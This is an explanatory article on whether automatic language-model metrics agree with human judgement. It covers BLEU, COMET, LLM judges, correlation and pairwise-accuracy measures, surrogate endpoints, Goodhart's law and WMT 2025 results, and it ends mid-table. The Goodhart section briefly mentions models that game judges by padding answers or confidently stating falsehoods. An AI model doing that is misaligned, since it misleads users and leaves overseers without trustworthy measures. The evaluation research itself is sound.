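# Do automatic metrics for language models agree with each other and with human judgement, and when can one stand in for another?

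## Metrics, human judgements and how their agreement is measured

Developers of language models often have to decide whether one piece of generated text is better than another, for example when they choose between two models or check whether a change to the training data helped. They usually trust human judgements most, but these are slow to collect. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) timed professional translators as they rated machine translations. In the main trial, the fastest set-up took 54 seconds per paragraph. At that pace, rating 20 systems' translations of 500 paragraphs once each takes about 150 hours. An automatic metric, meaning any procedure that scores a model's output without a person, can often do the job in minutes.

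A proxy is a score used in place of a measure or outcome that is harder to obtain, called the target. Researchers test whether a proxy can replace its target through meta-evaluation, in which they score the same outputs with the metric and with human raters and calculate how well the two sets of scores agree. There are several ways to calculate agreement, and a metric can do very well on one and badly on another. Most of these methods come from machine translation, where the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has tested metrics against human judgements since 2007. They also apply to summaries, chat answers and other text.

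### Automatic metrics

The oldest metrics count the words that an output shares with a reference, which is a human-written answer. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give the example of an Italian sentence that a system translates as "I don't speak Spanish!" instead of "We don't speak Italian." Two of the output's four words occur in the correct version, and so does one of its three word pairs. BLEU averages such shares over runs of one to four words (n-grams) and lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE, which is common for summaries, measures how much of the reference the output contains. Its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts have in the same order. chrF counts runs of characters, so "speak" and "speaks" still partly match. All of these metrics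 give the bad translation credit for "don't speak", although it has the wrong subject and the wrong language.

BERTScore compares words by similarity instead of requiring exact matches. A pre-trained network turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. BERTScore pairs each word of the output with the most similar word of the reference, does the same in the other direction, and combines the similarities into one score.

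COMET and MetricX also start from a pre-trained network, but their developers train it further to predict the scores that human raters gave to earlier translations. COMET-22 uses the source text, the translation and the reference. According to Lavie and colleagues, MetricX-25 starts from a language model with 12 billion parameters and is trained on WMT's human scores from 2015 to 2023. Some trained metrics, such as COMETKiwi, don't need a reference translation, so developers can use them on new text that doesn't have one.

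An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare outputs. The prompt can be a single line or a detailed procedure. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team has the judge check a translation against a rubric, list each problem with its type and severity, and then give a score from 0 to 100. The team averages the scores of two judge models.

Some tasks have answers that a program can check. For mathematics questions, the evaluator compares the model's final answers with the key and reports accuracy, the share of questions the model got right. For code, the evaluator runs unit tests, which check whether the model's program produces the expected outputs for known inputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule that gives each model one score.

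Loss is computed on an existing text, so the model doesn't need to generate any output. The evaluator records the probability the model gave to each next token (a word or part of a word). Loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens at every step. The same probabilities determine how far the model could compress the text, since a token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to store. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) ranks 80 models by compression on 14 categories of text, from news to Python code. Gemma-4-31B, for instance, has an overall compression rate of 6.00% (lower is better).

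### Human judgements

In the simplest human protocol, which translation researchers call direct assessment, raters give each output a single score. In MQM, expert annotators mark every faulty stretch of a translation, classify the error and grade its severity. The score is the sum of the penalties, generally −1 for each minor error and −5 for each major one, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error gets −7. In ESA, raters mark minor and major errors without classifying them by type, then choose an overall score from 0 to 100, so two translations with identical markings can still get different scores. The WMT 2025 guidance described 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect.

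In both protocols, the rater traditionally looks at one translation at a time. Zouhar and colleagues showed raters several translations of the same text side by side, restricted the scores to steps of five and attached a description to each range (65 to 80, for example, means the text needs light proofreading). With three translations shown together, the time per paragraph fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. WMT (2026) adopted this contrastive version of ESA, with three outputs at a time, as the target for that year's metrics.

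For open-ended chat, where no comparable protocol for absolute scores has taken hold, the usual human measure is a vote. On Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, a visitor reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raw win rates would be unfair to a model that happened to meet only strong opponents. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each model *i* a strength θᵢ and assuming that

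P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually convert these strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means an expected 64% of wins. Zouhar and colleagues object that such a ranking depends on a fitted model and is hard to interpret, whereas anybody can understand an average of ESA scores. The ratings are also purely relative. Adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change any predicted vote, so the ratings cannot show whether even the best model is good enough for a given use.

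*JudgeArena* (2026) estimates a model's LMArena rating from 1,000 comparisons in which an LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, picks the winner instead of human voters.

### System level and segment level

The scores in the table below are invented. Three systems each answer the same four inputs, and each cell gives the human score followed by the metric's score, both from 0 to 100.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average |
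|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 / 60 | 80 / 80 | 70 / 70 | 80 / 90 | 80 / 75 |
| System B | 70 / 70 | 90 / 50 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 70 / 60 |
| System C | 60 / 50 | 50 / 60 | 80 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 60 / 50 |

System-level agreement is about which system is better on average, as shown in the last column. Human and metric scores both rank the systems A, B, C, so their agreement at this level is perfect.

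Segment-level agreement is about how the metric and the raters score the outputs for a single input (a segment is the stretch of text that raters score as a unit). The metric does poorly at this level. On input 1, the raters scored A's output highest, but the metric scored B's highest. The metric also picked the wrong winner on inputs 2 and 3, and picked the right one only on input 4. Each input has three pairs of outputs, which makes twelve pairs in all. The metric put seven of them in the same order as the raters, compared with the six expected on average from random guessing.

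Both results can hold because the metric's mistakes don't always favour the same system. It undervalues B's output on input 2 and C's on input 3, and overvalues other outputs, so much of the error cancels out in the averages.

### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Three correlation coefficients are in common use, and all range from −1 to 1. Pearson's *r* is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It reaches 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's *r* calculated on the ranks instead of the scores. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. For the system averages in the invented table, Pearson is 0.99, and Spearman and Kendall are both 1.

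The coefficients can differ widely. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, constructed scores for a noisy metric and then added one point far from the others. Pearson rose to 0.99, while Kendall was only 0.82. In a real test, one terrible system can have the same effect, making a metric look excellent because it scores that system far below the rest. Rank-based measures resist such outliers, but they ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so a metric that swaps two neighbours in the ranking loses the same amount whether the two are nearly equal or far apart in quality. WMT has changed its choice of measure twice, using Spearman until 2013, then Pearson, and pairwise accuracy from 2021.

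Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric and the human judgements put in the same order. As Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, show, it is Kendall's τ on another scale. Without ties, every pair that is not in the same order is in the opposite order, so

τ = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1.

An accuracy of 90% corresponds to a τ of 0.8, and the seven pairs out of twelve in the invented table correspond to a τ of 0.17. Accuracy is easier to interpret because developers mostly use metrics to choose between two systems. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) preferred accuracy to correlation when they tested ROUGE-L and a GPT-4 judge, because correlations handle ties and scores on different scales poorly.

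Even the best metric normally can't reach perfect accuracy, because the human judgements it is compared with contain noise too. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points this out and recommends that organisers publish an upper bound alongside the results. The noise is considerable for single outputs. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators matched a gold standard built from their own revised scores on only 54.7% of pairs on average.

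Noise also means that some pairs of systems are practically tied, and ordinary pairwise accuracy then gives or withholds full credit for what amounts to a coin toss. Thompson and colleagues therefore proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which compares how clearly the human scores and the metric scores separate two systems. For each pair of systems they run a permutation test. It swaps the two systems' scores at random on some of the inputs, recalculates the difference between the averages, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these random differences that are at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that it is clearly worse, and 0.5 that the scores cannot separate the two. SPA is the average, over all pairs of systems, of

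1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|.

The invented table has four inputs, so there are only 16 possible ways of swapping. For A against B, three of the 16 give a difference as large as the real one with both the human scores and the metric's, so both p-values are 3/16 and the pair contributes 1. For A against C, the p-values are 2/16 with the human scores and 1/16 with the metric's, so the pair contributes 15/16. For B against C, they are 5/16 and 3/16, so the pair contributes 14/16. SPA is the average of the three contributions, 0.94, although pairwise accuracy is 1. SPA is lower because the metric separates C from the other two systems more sharply than the raters do.

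SPA also distinguishes better between metrics than pairwise accuracy does. On WMT's 2022 English–German data, Thompson and colleagues found that 21 metrics shared only 11 different values of pairwise accuracy, while SPA gave each metric its own value. When Lavie and colleagues replaced SPA with pairwise accuracy on the 2025 data, scores and rankings barely changed, but the metrics fell into 10 statistically distinct groups instead of 20.

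### Ties and large differences on single inputs

Segment-level agreement depends on which outputs are compared. If a researcher pools all outputs for all inputs and calculates one correlation, a metric can have a fairly high correlation just by predicting which inputs are hard. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) gives an example from WMT's 2024 data, in which one test metric used only the source text and not the translation. It ranked 13th of 26 by pooled Pearson correlation, ahead of BERTScore and chrF. The usual remedy is to compare outputs only with other outputs for the same input, as in the count of twelve pairs above.

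MQM scores come from counting errors, so many of these pairs are ties. In the 2022 English–German data, Deutsch and colleagues found that 53% of pairs of translations of the same input had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation had an error. Trained metrics with finely graded scores almost never produce ties (COMET-22 tied 1.3% of pairs), whereas a GPT-4 judge that tended to reuse a few round numbers tied 70%.

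The older variants of Kendall's τ handle ties badly. Suppose that raters give six outputs the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and misses all six ties. The variant that WMT used in 2021 and 2022 gives the two metrics almost equal values, 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues instead use the share of pairs that a metric orders or ties as the raters did, which is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second.

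That rule alone would be unfair to metrics like COMET, so they add tie calibration. A program treats any two metric scores that differ by less than a threshold ε as tied, tries every observed difference as a value for ε, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. The threshold is specific to the data. For Chinese–English, the best ε of 2021 did not work for 2022, probably because the share of human ties had risen from 23% to 41%. It also takes some care to read the resulting figures. On the English–German data a dummy metric that declares every pair a tie reaches 0.534, and the best real metric reached 0.605. (The invented table has no human ties, so calibration leaves its accuracy at 7/12, or 0.58.)

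Tie-calibrated accuracy still ignores the size of differences, so it penalises a metric as much for preferring a slightly worse translation as for preferring a disastrous one. DiIanni and Deutsch propose Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which takes the score difference between every two outputs for the same input, in both directions, pools these differences over all inputs, and correlates the human differences with the metric's. In the invented table PDP is 0.25. As a check, they treated scores from two further rounds of human annotation as if they came from metrics. One would expect human scores to rank highest, and in English–German PDP ranked them first and second, while tie-calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. However, a single extreme score can distort PDP, as it can any Pearson correlation.

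According to *Hy-MT3*, WMT used PDP at segment level and SPA at system level in 2026. In 2025, it used tie-calibrated accuracy at segment level. The top segment-level score rose from 0.558 in 2025 to 0.736 among official entries in 2026, but the two scores are on different scales, so the increase is not evidence that metrics improved.

### Which decision needs which level

Someone deciding which of two models to release, or whether a new training method helped, needs a metric that agrees with human judgement at the system level. The metric in the invented table would be good enough for this, because its scores and the raters' judgements both lead to choosing system A.

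Segment-level agreement matters when a program generates several candidate outputs and delivers the one with the highest metric score. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a competition for metrics that score translated speech, describes its segment-level measure as the ability to select the best translation of a single source. If a developer used the invented metric to choose among the three systems' outputs for each input, the delivered outputs would have an average human score of 75. Perfect choices would average 85. Using system A every time would average 80, so choosing outputs with the metric would give worse results than that, even though the metric ranks the systems perfectly.

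A third kind of decision concerns a single output on its own, such as whether to publish a translation before a person has checked it. This requires scores that mean the same thing across inputs, which comparing outputs for the same input does not test. WMT addressed this separately in 2026 by asking participants for a threshold above which a translation counts as free of errors. The invented metric would fail here too, because it gives 60 both to an output that the raters scored 90 and to one they scored 50.

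Benchmark accuracies and arena ratings each give one number per model, so comparing them can only test agreement at the system level. Even perfect agreement would not show which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

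## What a correlation between two metrics does and does not guarantee

Suppose a developer wants to use a cheap new metric, A, in place of human judgement. Instead of collecting human scores, the developer compares A with an established metric, B, and finds a correlation of 0.8. Earlier studies found that B also correlates with human scores at 0.8. These two figures guarantee only that A's correlation with human scores is at least 0.28, so A may not follow human judgement closely.

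### Correlation does not carry over

A post on the forum LessWrong, *when is correlation transitive*, proves the general rule. If A and B correlate at r₁, and B and C at r₂, then the correlation between A and C lies between

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

The proof starts by rescaling all three scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each of A and C then splits into a part that B predicts and a remainder that has no correlation with B:

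A = r₁B + √(1 − r₁²) × a
C = r₂B + √(1 − r₂²) × c

The remainders a and c also have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the two lines and taking the average gives the correlation between A and C, which is r₁r₂ plus the square-root term times the correlation between a and c. The correlation between a and c can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever r₁ and r₂ are, so the correlation between A and C can take any value in the range.

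| A with B | B with C | Lowest possible A with C | Product r₁r₂ | Highest possible A with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

The lowest possible value of the third correlation is above zero only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1. When the two known correlations are equal, both have to exceed 0.71. Their product is the average result if the parts of the other two scores that the shared score doesn't explain are uncorrelated on average, so it is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known about the three scores. *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance* (Dubrovskiy, 2022) proves a bound that is easier to work out in one's head. The third correlation falls short of 1 by at most twice the combined shortfall of the other two. Two correlations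 of 0.9 fall short by 0.2 in total, so the third is at least 0.6.

A simple example reproduces the 0.71 threshold. Suppose a maths score and a politeness score vary equally among models and have zero correlation with each other. If benchmark B is the average of the two, each score correlates with B at 0.71.

Automatic metrics often agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), automatic metrics correlated with one another at 0.78 or more on single sentences, while most of their correlations with human ratings were between 0.49 and 0.59. If a developer knew only that a new metric correlated with an old one at 0.78 and that the old one correlated with human ratings at 0.49, the new metric's correlation with those ratings could be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.93.

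### Similar models are harder to tell apart

Even a correlation measured directly against the target depends on which models the researcher included. Suppose that over all available models a metric correlates with human scores at 0.9. On rescaled scores,

human score = 0.9 × metric score + error.

A metric that correlates at 0.9 with human scores accounts for 0.9² = 0.81 of their variance, and error accounts for the other 0.19. In a group of similar models, the metric scores might have only a third of the original spread. Variance is the square of the spread, so the metric's contribution would fall to 0.81 / 9 = 0.09, while the error would stay at 0.19. The metric would then account for 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.19) = 32% of the variance, and the correlation would fall to √0.32 = 0.57.

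If *u* is the group's spread as a fraction of the full spread, the correlation within the group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Psychologists call this effect range restriction, and they usually calculate in the opposite direction, from the restricted correlation to the full-range one. A university that admits students by an entrance test learns the later grades only of those it admitted, so the correlation it observes between test and grades is too low. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives Thorndike's formula for recovering the full-range value, which is the formula above solved for r. It assumes that the relationship is a straight line, that the error is equally large everywhere, and that the university selected on the test itself. If the university selected on something else, such as a combination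 of test and interview, it needs a longer formula. A researcher who compares the top ten models on a leaderboard also needs the longer formula, unless the metric under study is the one that ranks the leaderboard.

The university needs the full-range correlation because its test has to sort all applicants, whereas a developer choosing between a few strong models needs the restricted-range correlation. If scores follow a bell curve, a metric with a correlation of 0.9 orders 86% of pairs correctly, and one with a correlation of 0.57 orders 69% correctly.

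Outliers can inflate Pearson's *r* by stretching the range of scores. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recalculated the correlations from WMT's 2019 test. For English–German, BLEU correlated with human scores at 0.97 over all 22 systems and at 0.81 without two outliers. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. YiSi-2 had correctly given one terrible system a low score, but was no better than chance on the rest. Removing outliers isn't always right, though, because it can hide a real error in the metrics. In Gujarati–English, most metrics gave a bad system too high a score, and BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when that system was removed.

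### Ten models are very few

Mathur and colleagues note that WMT usually had only 10 to 15 systems per language pair. The uncertainty this leaves is easy to calculate with Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation into a quantity whose error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3).

For r = 0.8, Fisher's z is 1.10. With ten models the standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.36 to 1.84, which corresponds to correlations from 0.34 to 0.95. With 50 models the correlation interval would be 0.67 to 0.88, and with four it would be −0.70 to nearly 1.

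Mathur and colleagues found swings of this size in real data. They sorted the German–English systems by quality and calculated the correlation between metric and human scores for each run of four neighbouring systems. For both BLEU and chrF, the correlation was perfect on the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 on the top four, which include three of the same systems. They concluded that there were too few systems to tell whether metrics fail on good translations, as other researchers had inferred from low correlations among the best systems.

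Scoring more outputs per model makes each model's average more precise, but the graph still has only ten points. The formula also treats the models as independent draws from a larger population. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### A metric can correlate well and still favour one kind of system

Suppose raters score five models from each of two developers. The first developer's models get 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points, and the second's get 52, 62, 72, 82 and 92. A metric reproduces these scores exactly, except that it adds 5 points to each of the first developer's models, perhaps because it rewards their writing style. Its correlation with the raters' scores is 0.98, and it orders 40 of the 45 pairs correctly. The other five are the closest pairs, and in each the metric ranks the first developer's model higher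 although the raters preferred the second's.

A correlation can also hide such a bias when the sample lacks the kind of system the metric underrates. BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, yet its correlation with human scores on German and English was low for most of 2006 to 2012 and much higher later. Mathur and colleagues mention as a possible reason that the earlier tests included strong rule-based translation systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores. Once most of those systems had left the competition, the correlation no longer revealed the bias.

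Bias matters most when a developer compares an old version of a system with a new one. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example of an LLM judge that marks each answer as good or bad. The judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 95% of bad ones. The old version gives good answers 63% of the time and the new one 65%. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, it measures the 2-point improvement as 1.7 points, which is too small but in the right direction. If it accepts only 87% of the new version's good answers because of their style, it passes 58.55% of the old answers and 58.30% of the new ones, so the improvement looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Judging more answers would make this estimate more precise without removing the bias. To find the bias, people have to label answers from both versions by hand.

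### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied for decades when one measure can stand in for another, because the outcome they care about, such as survival, can take years to observe. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as tumour growth in place of death from cancer.

*Informed decision‐making* quotes Prentice's strict 1989 definition, under which a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. The main criterion is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the true endpoint. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who got the treatment and those who didn't must have the same prospects for the true endpoint. To check this, a statistician predicts the true endpoint from the treatment, adds the surrogate to the regression, and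 sees whether the treatment's coefficient falls to zero.

For language models, the equivalent condition is that two answers with the same metric score are equally good on average, whichever version of the model wrote them. The biased judge above fails this condition because, when it gives old and new answers the same verdict, the new ones are more likely to be good.

Few surrogates meet the criterion, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes as a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* that the regression test can also mislead. Researchers assign the treatment at random, but not the surrogate, so a third factor may influence both the surrogate and the true endpoint.

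Shafie Khorassani and colleagues also give a medical example of the risk of trusting a correlation. Patients with irregular heartbeats (ventricular arrhythmias) were more likely to die of heart disease, and new drugs reduced the arrhythmias, so regulators approved them. A later randomised trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in people who had had a heart attack. According to Journal Watch's *final report cast study* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, against 26 of 743 on placebo.

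A treatment can make an outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways it can arise, each with a counterpart in language models.

The treatment may also affect the outcome in a way that the surrogate does not capture. If a developer trains a model to sound more confident, a judge may score its answers higher while users are harmed by false statements that the model now makes confidently.

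Two metrics may also correlate because a third factor affects both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers are both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but making an answer longer without adding information does not improve it.

Finally, a gain on the metric may not benefit users. A new version of a model might score higher on thousands of easy prompts, where users notice no difference, and do worse on the hard prompts they care about.

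In all three cases, the correlation among existing outputs is real, but it doesn't show whether a change that moves the proxy also moves the target through the same mechanism, which is what matters when substituting one for the other.

### Correlating changes instead of scores

A single trial cannot rule out the paradox, so the approach of Shafie Khorassani and colleagues uses data from many. The researcher estimates the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true endpoint in each past trial, then checks how well the first effect predicts the second across trials. Even a strong correlation between these effects leaves some risk of the paradox if the effects are small, since a treatment with a slightly positive effect on the surrogate can easily have a slightly negative effect on the true endpoint.

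Schultzberg applies this to software companies, treating each product change as a trial. The surrogate is an offline evaluation, and the true endpoint comes from an A/B test, in which some users get the old version and others get the new one. Schultzberg proves that this kind of validity can hold without Prentice's, and vice versa. Agreement between a judge and human raters, or between a benchmark and human preferences across models, establishes neither kind of validity.

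Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that improvements in a customer-support agent's evaluation score explain 60% of the variance in its true effect on resolved requests, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.77. The company will release a change without an A/B test only if the risk that it does no good is at most 10%. To meet that standard, the change must improve the evaluation score by at least 2.94 points. About 14% of changes do, 6% look bad enough to drop, and 80% still need an A/B test.

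The company could also underestimate how good its evaluation is, because both measured effects contain sampling noise. In this example, the noise would reduce the observed figure from 60% to 24%. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known noise variance before calculating the correlation.

Conversely, pooling different kinds of changes can create a correlation that is absent within each kind. Schultzberg constructs two classes of changes in which the proxy has no relation to the outcome within either class, but one class raises both on average and the other lowers both. Pooled together, they have a correlation of 0.9. Each class has slightly less than a third of the total spread, so the range-restriction formula would predict a correlation of about 0.55 within a class. The actual correlation is 0, because the formula wrongly assumes that a single straight line describes all the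 data. According to Schultzberg, the extreme case of such pooling is when developers use benchmark comparisons across models of very different ability to justify decisions about small changes.

The one test on real data uses 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After the noise correction, changes in the rating explained only 2.3% of the variance in the effect on clicks. The rule would have allowed a headline to be released without an A/B test only if its rating improved by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Clear headlines don't necessarily attract more clicks, so a judge prompted to predict clicks might have done better.

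A company that releases changes based on the evaluation alone no longer runs A/B tests on them, so it would not notice if high scores stopped leading to better outcomes. Schultzberg proposes continuing to A/B test a random fraction of these changes.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, make a similar argument about experiments that use language models to simulate users. Random assignment makes an experiment on people valid by design, but an experiment on simulated users is valid only if certain assumptions hold. Past data can show that some of these assumptions are false, but cannot confirm that they hold.

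### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The usual modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart comes from choosing the models with the highest scores. High scores are partly due to luck, so this selects for positive errors as well as quality. If the metric is the target plus an independent, normally distributed error of equal variance, a model that scores 3 points above average on the metric is, on average, only 1.5 points above average on the target. This happens with every imperfect metric, but choosing by the metric still helps.

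Depending on the kind of error in a metric, its correlation with the target may not hold among the top scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses errors that follow a power law, which makes huge errors much more common than a bell curve does. If the error has a thicker tail than the target, metric and target correlate negatively among the top scores. An ordinary correlation coefficient doesn't show this, since it mostly reflects the many cases in the middle. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to errors that depend on the target.

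Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held in the usual range no longer holds outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. A benchmark in which 3% of the official answers are wrong has a similar limit. A higher score can mean a more capable model up to 97%, but a model can only score above that by reproducing errors in the answer key.

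In causal Goodhart, the case that Prentice's criterion addresses, someone intervenes to raise the metric, but the intervention doesn't affect the target in the way the correlation suggested. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, pupils' scores on two tests correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains that skill, the scores may rise, but the correlation between the tests is likely to fall. Another example is padding answers to raise their scores from a judge that favours length.

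In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the metric for their own aims. The standard story, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Companies that gain customers from a high leaderboard rank have a similar incentive to raise their scores in whatever way is easiest.

A correlation among existing models helps predict the regressional loss, at least when errors are roughly normal. It is little help in predicting the other three, because they depend on scores, interventions or incentives that were absent when the researcher measured the correlation.

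### Two benchmarks can agree because they share a flaw

So far the target has been something people can measure, even if slowly. But researchers often present benchmarks as measures of an ability, such as reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists ask whether such tests have construct validity, meaning that the score is good evidence for claims about the ability.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, searched for those about benchmarks and language models, and screened the results with GPT-4o mini. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers and kept 445 that each introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

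About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 43% reused data from existing benchmarks, and 39% used at least some questions chosen because they were readily available. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between these percentages mean little. The review covers papers only through 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

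Researchers often defend a benchmark by showing that it agrees with another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge. But scores will also converge if the benchmarks share a flaw, and the review shows how easily that happens. Benchmarks that reuse the same questions inherit the same mistakes. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review require a structured output format such as JSON, which is difficult for some models whatever the subject. Questions from an exam that pupils sit without calculators will use convenient numbers, so the scores will not predict how models handle awkward ones. Models may also have seen the questions during training. On GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, scores drop significantly when researchers substitute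 new questions of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of such contamination.

Two benchmarks can correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the ability they are meant to measure. Suppose that scores on two maths benchmarks are each the sum of three independent parts: mathematical ability with a variance of 1, skill with the answer format with a variance of 1, and noise specific to each benchmark with a variance of 0.5. The benchmarks share the first two parts, so they correlate with each other at 2 / 2.5 = 0.80, but each correlates with mathematical ability at only 1 / √2.5 = 0.63. If the designers removed the effect of answer format from both, the correlation between the benchmarks would fall to 0.67, while each one's correlation with ability would rise to 0.82.

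For this reason psychologists also require discriminant validity: a test should correlate less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. If two multiple-choice maths benchmarks correlate as strongly with a multiple-choice history benchmark as with each other, their agreement is poor evidence that they measure maths. The cause could be the format, or a general ability that helps with both subjects. A researcher needs maths and history tests in another format to distinguish between these explanations.

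## Machine translation: automatic scores tested against professional raters

Researchers have compared metrics with human judgement for longer in machine translation than in any other language task. One reason is that the source text fixes what a translation should say, so raters can point to errors more easily than in a story or a piece of advice. The other is that the organisers of WMT's translation competition collect human ratings to rank the entries, and developers can test their metrics on the same ratings. WMT's archive holds raters' rankings of competing translations from 2008 to 2015, direct assessments from 2016 to 2022, MQM annotations from 2020 to 2024 and ESA scores from 2025.

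BLEU dates from 2002, before this archive existed, and chrF from 2015. Neither needs training data. As the archive grew, developers could train metrics on it. COMET-22, for example, was trained mostly on direct assessments collected between 2017 and 2019. Trained metrics did so well that the organisers of the 2022 test put "Stop using BLEU" in the title of their results paper. *HydraQE* (2026), which presents a metric for speech translation, still cites that paper. But in 2025, BLEU and chrF unexpectedly did better than most of the trained metrics.

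### The 2025 test

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, from English–Chinese to English–Maasai. Nine of the metrics were baselines, 27 came from research teams, and 12 were general-purpose language models that the organisers prompted with the same template. For each language pair, the metrics scored the output of about 20 translation systems.

To make the material hard, the organisers used a program to select source texts that it predicted would be difficult to translate. They also made each segment a paragraph, whereas segments up to 2024 had been single sentences. Raters used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two, Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean. They rated only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most from each other.

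Professional translators wrote references for 14 of the pairs. The table shows the average results of 12 of the metrics on those pairs, measured by soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) at system level and tie-calibrated accuracy at segment level.

| Metric | How it works | Needs a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | language model, organisers' prompt | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
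| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's reasoning model o3, prompted | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | language model, organisers' prompt | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | GPT-4.1 mini, prompted | no | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of embeddings | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | shared runs of characters | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | shared runs of words | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
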